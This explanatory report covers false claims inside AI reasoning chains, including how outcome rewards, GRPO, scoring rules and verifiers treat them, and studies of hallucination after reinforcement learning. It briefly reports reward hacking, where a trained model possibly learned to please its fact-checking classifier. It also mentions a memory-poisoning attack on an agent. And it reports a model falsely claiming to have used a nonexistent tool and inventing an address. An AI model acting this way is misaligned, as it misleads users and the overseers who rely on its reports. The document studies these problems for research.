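# Training AI models to avoid false claims throughout their reasoning, not only in their answers

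## How a right answer can rest on a false claim

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text before it answers. This text, called a "reasoning chain" or "chain" here, is also known as a chain of thought, trace or thinking. A chain may run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Developers usually train these models by rewarding right answers, which has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. But some statements in a chain can be false even when the answer is right. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to train models to be truthful in the chain as well as in the answer.

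*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-documented early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The training prompt required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not specify how to reason. In one sample from training, the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides, rearranged the result into a fourth-degree polynomial, then broke off with "Wait, wait" and started over from the original equation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that find a similar pattern in many chains of reasoning: the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts, reworks the attempt one or more times and then decides on an answer.

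### One false date, two questions

Suppose someone asks a model whether the author of *Frankenstein* was born before 1800. The model writes that Mary Shelley wrote the novel, that she was born in 1792, and that 1792 comes before 1800, so it answers yes.

The answer is right and the date is wrong. Shelley was born in August 1797, according to a timeline from Oxford's History of Science Museum. (The slip is a plausible one: 1792 is the birth year of her husband Percy, who was five years older.)

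A response-level score depends only on the final answer, so this response gets full marks. A chain-level score also depends on the intermediate claims, the statements inside the chain that can be true or false. Of the three here, the authorship and the comparison of 1792 with 1800 are true, and the birth year is false. The chain therefore scores two out of three, or zero if any false claim fails the chain. Researchers use both of these scoring rules and others.

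Any birth year before 1800 would have produced the same yes, so the mistake didn't lower the score. The same mistake would matter if the question were how old the author was when the novel came out. *Frankenstein* appeared in January 1818, when Shelley was 20. A model with the right birth month and the same wrong year will answer 25, and its response-level score will be zero.

Right answers with bad reasoning behind them are also common in real model outputs. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students check solutions that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 of the answers right, or 80.1%. The students judged the reasoning sound in 39.7% of the 146 cases, or about half of the right answers. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the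 models got 13 answers right, none by sound reasoning. The students also failed solutions that guessed from a pattern or left a logical gap, so these figures are not a rate of false claims. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers often come with invalid reasoning in grade-school mathematics as well, and more often on the harder problems.

### Three kinds of truthfulness

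People can mean different things when they call a chain of reasoning truthful or faithful. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, distinguishes three properties. Factuality is whether a claim is true of the world. Source faithfulness is whether the supplied evidence, such as a document the user attached, supports the claim. Process faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. "Hallucination" refers to failures of the first two, meaning generated content that is false or that lacks support in the source the task requires.

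A claim can be factual without being faithful to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election, but a summarization model wrote 2016, which was correct. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, and they were willing to accept such additions where they improve a summary. However, over 90% of the additions that had no basis in the source article were wrong.

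Process faithfulness is different because it concerns the relation between the text and the model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns against confusing the two. Every claim is true in the chain "Shelley was born in 1797, 1797 is before 1800, so yes", but the chain is not process-faithful if the model would have answered yes whatever date it contained. The chain with 1792 is false about Shelley, yet it could accurately record how the model arrived at yes. To find out whether either chain is process-faithful, researchers have to alter it and see whether the answer changes, since reading it is not enough.

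### What an outcome reward does to the false date

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt that includes its chain of thought and answer. A program scores the rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in nearly this way. The model earned one reward for correct answers, which were checked by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions or running code against test cases, and another for putting the tags in place. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose this deliberately because its researchers suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a trained model as the scorer because they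 had observed that such scorers are susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm behind this was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question (16 of them for R1-Zero) and grades each one against the others. If there are $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

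$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage sets how strongly training makes a token more likely or less likely. Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. To see how it enters the update, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ of rollout $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Training then maximizes an average, over all tokens and rollouts, of

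$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

A positive advantage rewards raising the token's probability, and a negative one rewards lowering it. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by much more than a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in one round. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

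Here are four imaginary rollouts for the question about Shelley's birth.

| Rollout | Contents of the chain | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shelley was born in 1797 | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Shelley was born in 1792 | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Shelley was born in 1797, but the book dates from 1818 | No | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Shelley was born in 1802 | No | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The tokens that spell "1792" in rollout 2 get +1, the same as the tokens that spell "1797" in rollout 1. The tokens that spell the true date in rollout 3 get −1 because the chain later compared the wrong year with 1800.

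The size of the advantage depends on the version of the formula. It is 1 if the standard deviation divides by $G$, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), and about 0.87 if it divides by $G-1$. Some recent work, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +0.5 and −0.5. In all of these versions, the false date gets the same advantage as the rest of its rollout. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) objects to this uniformity and argues that training should encourage true statements and penalize false ones whether or not the answer is right.

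An outcome reward can sometimes work against false claims. If the training set also contains the question about Shelley's age, rollouts with 1792 will tend to answer 25, and the false date will get a negative advantage there. How strongly training discourages a false claim therefore depends on how often the claim changes the answer. For a yes-or-no question with a generous cutoff, that may hardly ever happen. If all four rollouts answer yes, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question provides no signal about the date.

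### Why the chain matters if the answer is right

The most obvious reason to care about false claims in a model's reasoning is that people read it. Yu and colleagues note that some providers show the full chain, some show a summary and some show nothing. A student who reads the full chain in the Shelley example learns a wrong birth year, and the correct answer makes that year seem right. Safety researchers also read chains to catch signs of misbehavior, which *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes as a key tool for oversight.

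Later steps also draw on earlier ones. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* with short factual questions that Gemini-2.5-Flash had to answer from memory. They sampled 100 chains per question, extracted the facts each chain mentioned, and had the same model check each fact separately using web search. On the SimpleQA-Verified question set, chains with only true facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

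Part of that gap must come from the questions, since hard questions tend to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains with and without false facts for the same question. A gap remained, though it looks much smaller. The lines they fitted had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This comparison still doesn't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer. Nobody inserted the false facts, as Yu and colleagues point out, so chains that contain them may differ in other ways. In the same data, between a quarter and a third of the chains with a false fact still ended in a right answer, as in the Shelley example, and an outcome reward would reinforce all of them.

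Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, may store what they write in their own memory or in memory shared with other agents. An unsupported claim from one task can then become context for the next. A stored "1792" would be harmless until someone asked about Shelley's age. How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown. Yu and colleagues stress that a stored claim does damage only if it is reused before an independent check corrects it. The direct evidence they found comes from an attack that planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory.

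### The chain as a workspace

One serious argument for leaving the chain alone is that it is closer to scratch paper than to testimony. Working through a hard problem involves guesses, many of them wrong, and a wrong guess that the model later discards may do no harm. It may even help, if ruling it out narrows the search. Yu and colleagues grant the main point, that an error does not propagate if the model mentions it in the chain and then drops it.

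Some of the benefit of a reasoning chain does not depend on its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's chains with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning switched off to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The extra tokens apparently let the model do computation that the text does not express. However, filler never matched the performance of genuine chains, and a separate experiment showed that the recalled facts help, so the content also matters.

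Careless scoring of a chain of reasoning can also penalize solutions that correct their own mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three process reward models, which score a solution step by step. All the test solutions reached the right answer, but one set had no mistakes and the other had mistakes that the solutions later corrected. The best model judged 98% of the first set correctly and 88% of the second. The other two fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. The paper proposes labeling a step that follows a mistake as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

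The protection that the workspace argument offers in practice depends on how often models correct themselves, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. After a chain reached its first candidate answer, over 90% of later reconsiderations confirmed that answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures leave out guesses that a model tried and dropped before its first answer, where much of the useful scratch work may happen. Still, they suggest that a phrase like "Wait, wait" is weak evidence of a real correction. *FoE* (2026) adds that when a chain continues to second and later solutions, refusals to correct and "fake corrections" displace true ones.

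The workspace argument covers claims that the model actually withdraws in its chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes a similar scoring rule for chains that backtrack, which removes whatever has been retracted and judges the derivation that remains. A model that wrote 1792, noticed that this was Percy's birth year and changed it to 1797 would pass. The chain in the original example would fail because 1792 had not been retracted when the model answered yes.

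## How false claims in a reasoning chain are counted

The chain with Shelley's wrong birth year scored two out of three under one rule and zero under another. To count the false claims in a chain, researchers must decide how to divide the text, what to check each piece against, which verdicts to allow and how to combine the verdicts. Published error rates differ in all of these choices, so two rates often can't be compared even when both are percentages.

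### Dividing the chain

The sentence "Mary Shelley, who was born in London in 1792, wrote *Frankenstein*" is false as a whole, but it contains three atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves: she was born in London, she was born in 1792, and she wrote the novel. Only the year is wrong, so the error rate is 100% when counted by sentence and 33% when counted by atomic claim.

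Atomic claims locate an error most precisely, but a language model usually has to extract them, and each additional claim requires another check. Sentences are easy for a program to find. A step is less clearly defined. It is a part of the chain that does one thing, such as one line of algebra, and researchers draw its boundaries in different places. Yu and colleagues point out that grouping a correct operation with a faulty one makes it harder to tell where the first error is. They also note that a sentence can be the right size for checking against a source and still contain several calculations that need separate checks. They think finer division is useful only if it changes what someone can repair.

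Many sentences in a chain, such as "Let me check that again," contain no factual claim. A scoring rule that counts them as true understates the chain's error rate. If 2 out of 10 factual sentences are false, the error rate is 20%, but adding 30 such remarks and counting them as true lowers it to 5%.

### Choosing a reference and a verdict

A checker can compare a claim with a supplied document to test source faithfulness, with what is known about the world to test factuality, or with the earlier steps of the chain to test logic. These checks catch different mistakes. "Mary Shelley was born in August 1792, so she was 25 in January 1818" passes a logical check but fails a factual one, because the arithmetic is valid but the date is false. In "Mary Shelley was born in London, so she was born before 1800", both halves are true, but only a logical check would catch that the second doesn't follow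 from the first.

A reasoning chain can be logically sound but start from a false premise. Yu and colleagues describe this in graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors. Models invented connections and then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph. A checker could miss this error if it looked only at the logic, but would find it by comparing the chain with the puzzle in the prompt.

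The choice of verdicts depends on what the claims are checked against. If the task requires support from a document, a claim without that support fails. In an open-ended search, failing to find a source doesn't show that the claim is false. Yu and colleagues therefore use three verdicts (supported, unsupported and unknown) and never count an unknown claim as supported. Suppose a chain has 50 claims, of which 40 are supported, 2 are unsupported and 8 are unknown. The error rate is 4% if the unknown claims are included in the total but not counted as errors, 4.8% if they are dropped, and 20% if they count as errors.

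### Four ways to add up the verdicts

Let a chain have $n$ sentences, and let $e_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is false and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the set of sentences that the answer depends on. Four totals are useful:

- The false-sentence share is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$.
- The clean-chain rate is the share of chains with no false sentence, so $\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i = 0$.
- The clean-support rate is the share of chains with no false sentence in $D$, so $\sum_{i \in D} e_i = 0$.
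- The first-error position is the smallest $i$ for which $e_i = 1$.

The table applies them to the original Shelley chain and to a variant. In the variant, the model writes that Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, that it came out in 1816 (the correct year is 1818), that she was born in 1797, and that 1797 is before 1800. The last column gives the expected result for 50-sentence chains in which each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being false.

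| Total | Chain with the false birth year | Chain with the false publication year | 50 sentences, 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-sentence share | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 5% |
| Clean-chain rate | Fails | Fails | 7.7% |
| Clean-support rate | Fails | Passes | 77%, if the answer depends on 5 sentences |
| First-error position | Sentence 2 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 14 or earlier in half of chains |

If each sentence a model writes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a 50-sentence chain has only a 7.7% chance ($0.95^{50}$) of containing no false claims. If the answer depends on only five of those sentences, the chance that all five are true is 77% ($0.95^5$), so the model can still support most of its answers properly.

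These figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose that 100 chains of 50 sentences contain 250 false sentences, again 5%. Those sentences could fill five chains and leave the other 95 clean, or they could be spread two or three to a chain and leave none clean. A false-sentence share of 5% is therefore compatible with a clean-chain rate anywhere from 0% to 95%, so if a paper reports only one of these figures, readers can't work out the other.

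The choice matters even more when the count is used as a training reward. A model can lower its share of false sentences by padding the chain with safe, true ones. Padding doesn't raise the clean-chain rate, but shortening the chain does, since a 10-sentence chain with the same 5% chance of error per sentence is clean 60% of the time. The first-error position helps in deciding where to restart a chain, but it ranks a chain whose only false sentence is its second below one with forty false sentences starting at the tenth.

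The clean-support rate fits best with the argument that a chain is a workspace, because a guess that the model tried and dropped falls outside $D$. Its weakness is that $D$ can be hard to identify, since chains leave out prerequisites and sometimes derive the same claim twice. Yu and colleagues warn that treating every neighboring step as dependent can make an isolated error look as if it had spread. Even a correct $D$ describes only the written derivation. It doesn't show whether the model's computation used those sentences, which is a question of process faithfulness.

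### Recording what went wrong

A single total also hides the kind of error, which matters to anyone who wants to fix it. Yu and colleagues propose a record called UIPCA with five separate fields:

- U is an unsupported premise.
- I is an invalid inference.
- P, for propagation, is a later step that depends on a confirmed error.
- C is a contradiction between the answer and the visible chain.
- A is an action that breaks a policy fixed in advance, such as answering without a required check.

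Each field is 1 if the failure is confirmed, 0 if it is ruled out, and unknown otherwise. The original Shelley chain would get U = 1 for the birth year and P = 1 because the comparison with 1800 reuses that year. It would get I = 0 and C = 0 because the comparison is valid and the answer agrees with it. A is unknown because nobody set a policy.

In one of the survey's worked cases, the model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. Its chain gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, gets three more remainders wrong, and multiplies them to reach 27 instead of 3. I and P are 1, and C is 0 because the answer agrees with the bad arithmetic. In another case, the chain contains a faulty inference that nothing later uses, and the model then picks an answer option that contradicts its own correct results, so I is 1, P is 0 and C is 1. A response-level score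 marks both answers wrong, but the remainder problem needs a correction near the start and a recalculation of everything after it, while the other needs a check of the final choice against the working.

Two members of the survey's laboratory tested the record by labeling 48 full chains independently, with 334 steps in all. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance,

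$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.653 for unsupported premises, 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.858 for propagation. It was 1.000 for contradictions between chain and answer, though only four chains had one. The annotators chose the same location for the first error in 41 of the 48 chains.

The lowest kappa, 0.653, is for unsupported premises, the kind of error that the false birth year illustrates. If each annotator had flagged a tenth of the steps, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.653 would mean that they agreed on about 94% of steps. Most of that agreement would be on steps that neither flagged. Of the steps that one annotator flagged, the other would have flagged only about 69%.

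The real task is probably harder than this test. Both annotators received chains already divided into steps, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have divided the chains the same way. The test also did not validate the map of which steps depend on which.

### Small verifier errors add up

Human labels are too slow and expensive for training runs with many thousands of chains, so researchers use a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a claim or step is supported or correct. Even a good verifier can wrongly reject many long chains. If it wrongly flags 3% of true sentences, independently of each other, a flawless 50-sentence chain passes without a flag with probability $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%. To pass flawless chains of this length 90% of the time, the verifier could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of true sentences.

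False alarms distort the false-sentence share less, since the same verifier would report an average of 3% on flawless chains. But they can still make up much of what the verifier flags. If 5% of sentences are false and the verifier catches 90% of those, it flags 4.5% of all sentences correctly and 2.85% wrongly, so about four in ten flags are false alarms. If only 1% of sentences are false, more than three in four flags are false alarms. The proportion therefore rises as models improve. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark called HALLMARK for the similar result that false alarms can dominate in practice even when a verifier catches most real errors.

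False alarms also make the measured position of the first error less reliable. If the first false sentence is number 30, a verifier that wrongly flags 3% of true sentences reaches it without a false alarm only 41% of the time. A training method that restarts chains from the first flagged sentence would therefore often restart from a true one.

Several benchmarks test verifiers directly. REVEAL contains human labels for chains that answer general-knowledge questions, with separate labels for whether the evidence supports a step and whether the step is logically correct. PRMBench alters sound solutions to introduce particular flaws, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. In ProcessBench, the verifier must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy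 on flawless ones, so a verifier that found 90% of first errors but passed only 22% of flawless solutions would score about 35%.

Even a verifier with a good benchmark score may share false beliefs with the model it checks if both come from the same family or had similar training. Their agreement is then weak evidence that a claim is true. A verifier that also has 1792 as Shelley's birth year will pass the false sentence every time, so averaging over more chains won't help. Yu and colleagues recommend checking verifiers against outside evidence and keeping a stable set of reference cases, so that a change in the verifier isn't mistaken for an improvement in the model.

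### Factual accuracy inside the chains of ten models

Jiao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Trustworthy Reasoning*, measured factual accuracy inside the chains of ten reasoning models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier. They split each chain at blank lines and at the words "First," "Next," "Finally" and "Wait." A small language model, fine-tuned as a fact-checking classifier, then labeled each piece true or false. The score was the share of pieces labeled true, which is one minus the false-sentence share, except that it counts pieces rather than sentences. Jiao and colleagues also trained four of the smaller models to raise this score.

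| Model | Pieces labeled true | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.0% | |
| OpenAI o1 | 82.6% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 81.9% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on mathematics with GRPO | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.0% | |
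| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | 42.2% | 92.1% |

There are good reasons to doubt this result, which implies that more than one piece in six was false even in the best models. One reason is that a model with half a billion parameters ranks ahead of QwQ-32B, which is about sixty times larger. That would be surprising if the ranking really reflected factual knowledge.

Jiao and colleagues trained the classifier on about 6,000 questions with reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 generated from Wikipedia passages, and on false versions made by swapping names, dates and places at random. One false version gave the actor Gene Wilder the life dates of the Victorian poet Adelaide Anne Procter. Swaps like this are often easier to spot than a birth date that is off by five years. The classifier also received only the question and the reasoning, with no source document, so it had to rely on what a model of at most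 7 billion parameters had stored from its own training.

On 1,000 test samples, the best classifier was right 97.2% of the time. By the paper's labels, only 131 of those samples were true, so a program that answered "false" every time would have been right on 86.9%. The classifier wrongly rejected 15 of the 131 true samples, or 11.5%, and wrongly accepted 13 of the 869 false ones, or 1.5%. With those error rates, a model that never wrote anything false would score about 88.5%, and o1's 82.6% would correspond to an actual accuracy of about 93%. This correction is rough, because error rates on doctored Wikipedia text may not apply to o1's reasoning. OpenAI also doesn't publish o1's full chain, so the figure for o1 can't cover all of its reasoning.

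The training used GRPO with a reward that combined the share of pieces that the classifier passed, the similarity of the answer to a reference answer, the format and the length. When Jiao and colleagues trained the distilled 0.5B model without the classifier's part of the reward, the share of pieces labeled true rose only from 42.2% to 43.5%. With the full reward, it rose to 92.1%.

The gain is hard to interpret because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the score. Jiao and colleagues tested five fine-tuned classifiers, and none accepted more than 88.5% of true samples, yet the trained model scored 92.1%. Either the classifier makes fewer mistakes on this model's chains than on its own test set, or the training partly taught the model to write text the classifier accepts, which would be reward hacking.

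A case study in the paper suggests how this might happen without any deceit. Before training, a model was asked about morphine for a vomiting one-year-old. It recommended the drug and calculated a dose, which is dangerous advice. After training, it gave a much better response, using phrases such as "I'm not certain" and recommending seeing a professional. But an admission of uncertainty contains no claim about morphine that could be false, so a chain's accuracy can rise because the model claims less. Distinguishing this from better recall would require counting the claims as well as grading them.

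Final-answer accuracy changed very little. For the 1.5B model, it rose from 82.4% to 83.2% on the MATH-500 problem set and from 33.8% to 34.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the chains did become more truthful, an outcome reward would barely have increased.

### What the headline figures count

The hallucination rates that companies and testers publish for current models mostly cover false claims in answers. FaithRL, a training method that restarts a reasoning chain from its first unsupported sentence, was published with a direct measurement of the gap between chain and answer. The best-known rankings don't include such a measurement.

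A prominent example is AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The version in the company's main index has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

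The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, with the lowest rate at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%, because a model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer.

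Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions answered correctly, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, and 0 means equal numbers of each. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The same results can therefore yield an error rate of 12% or 57%, depending on the denominator. Yu and colleagues, who audited 58 sources on whether better reasoning reduces factual accuracy, list willingness to answer as one factor that confuses such comparisons.

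None of these numbers depends on the chain. A model could write fifty false sentences, decline to answer, and improve its hallucination rate.

OpenAI's recent figures have the same limit. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the model as a significant step up on factuality. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that the error rate on OpenAI's own tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort, and interprets the lower figure as about one response in six. If 16.7% were instead the share of false claims, and errors were independent, about 84% of responses with ten claims would contain at least one false claim. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the same model, has a section on hallucinations and another on cases that users flagged. Users can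 flag only what they see, and OpenAI does not normally show them the full reasoning chain.

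## Whether rewarding only right answers makes reasoning less truthful

An outcome reward can leave a false date in a chain of thought, but training with one doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful than it was before. Two companies published results in early 2025 that seemed to conflict. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on short factual questions after its reasoning training, while OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the older o1.

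### More claims, right and wrong

OpenAI's figures came from PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a software developer who reposted the results, found the increase interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations, based on the assumption that OpenAI's two rates are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong share of attempted answers |
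|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* attributes the gap between o1 and o3 to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. This fits the numbers, since on the assumption above, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 attempted 63%. Right answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong answers by 17, so o3 also got a larger share of its attempts wrong.

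o3 gives more right answers than the earlier model, but it also hallucinates twice as often. R1 could likewise have a higher factual score than its predecessor and still give more false answers, if it declines fewer questions.

### Twelve pairs of models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in how developers train their models. One common stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example chains and answers, often written by a stronger model. Another is reinforcement learning (RL) with an outcome reward. Some developers use SFT and then RL, and others use only one.

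Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which its creators selected to be hard for GPT-4. TriviaQA has 17,944, and Yao and colleagues removed the accompanying passages so models had to answer from memory. The figures are percentages of right answers, first for the non-reasoning model and then for the reasoning model.

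| Training | Counterpart | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
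| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
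| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. The other eight all got worse on average across the two tests, and four of them got worse on each.

The pairs in the table aren't all comparable. The two Qwen3-32B rows are one model with its thinking mode switched off and on, so that pair doesn't show the effect of training. For GLM-4-Z1-9B, the developer had not released the starting model, so Yao and colleagues used a related chat model. They also couldn't run DeepSeek's base model, so they used the finished DeepSeek-V3. Only the GLM-4-32B pair compares a base model with the result of both stages, and its gains were 0.6 and 2.7 points.

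Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, since a model that gives no answer scores the same as one that gives a false answer. For example, when asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one false quotation until it reached its length limit. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to look for such loops in the chains behind wrong answers. On SimpleQA, it found them in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. It also found final answers that did not match the chain in 4.6% and 1.0%, respectively, but most wrong answers had neither fault.

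The evidence suggests that the losses don't come from heavy retraining overwriting what a model knows. On average, the parameters of GLM-4-Z1-32B moved almost 300 times as far from their starting values as those of DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM improved and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

Yao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on uncertainty. They asked each question ten times and compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The average mismatch fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B and rose for the three single-stage models they tested, which suggests that those models had become more consistent in their mistakes. Yao and colleagues also argue that single-stage training erases information about uncertainty from inside the model. They base this on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict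 whether it will answer correctly. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the same models' scores on TriviaQA. One probe's accuracy is listed as 15.5%, although reversing its yes-or-no output would raise that to 84.5%. These figures are probably a mistake, and the argument about internal uncertainty shouldn't rest on them.

Hu and colleagues describe the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL) as debated. Li and Ng, who developed a training method that checks each sentence against evidence, found that RL often increased hallucination even after SFT.

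### Inventing tools

Yao and colleagues studied models that other people had trained, but Yin, Sha and colleagues trained their own for *The Reasoning Trap* (2025, revised 2026). They measured an unusual kind of hallucination involving tools, which are functions that a model can call, such as a weather lookup.

The benchmark covers 296 tools and has two tests. In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the model has one tool that is useless for the request, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both is to admit that the necessary tool is missing. When a user asked for a restaurant's address through a tool that didn't exist, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The hallucination rate is the share of responses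 that a judge model, DeepSeek-R1, marked as failures.

Yin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a synthetic set of tasks that require several tool calls, and rewarded only the outcome. As the model got better at the tasks, its hallucination rate rose on both tests. The model may simply have learned to call tools more readily, so the researchers also trained the same starting model on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Accuracy in mathematics rose, and so did both hallucination rates.

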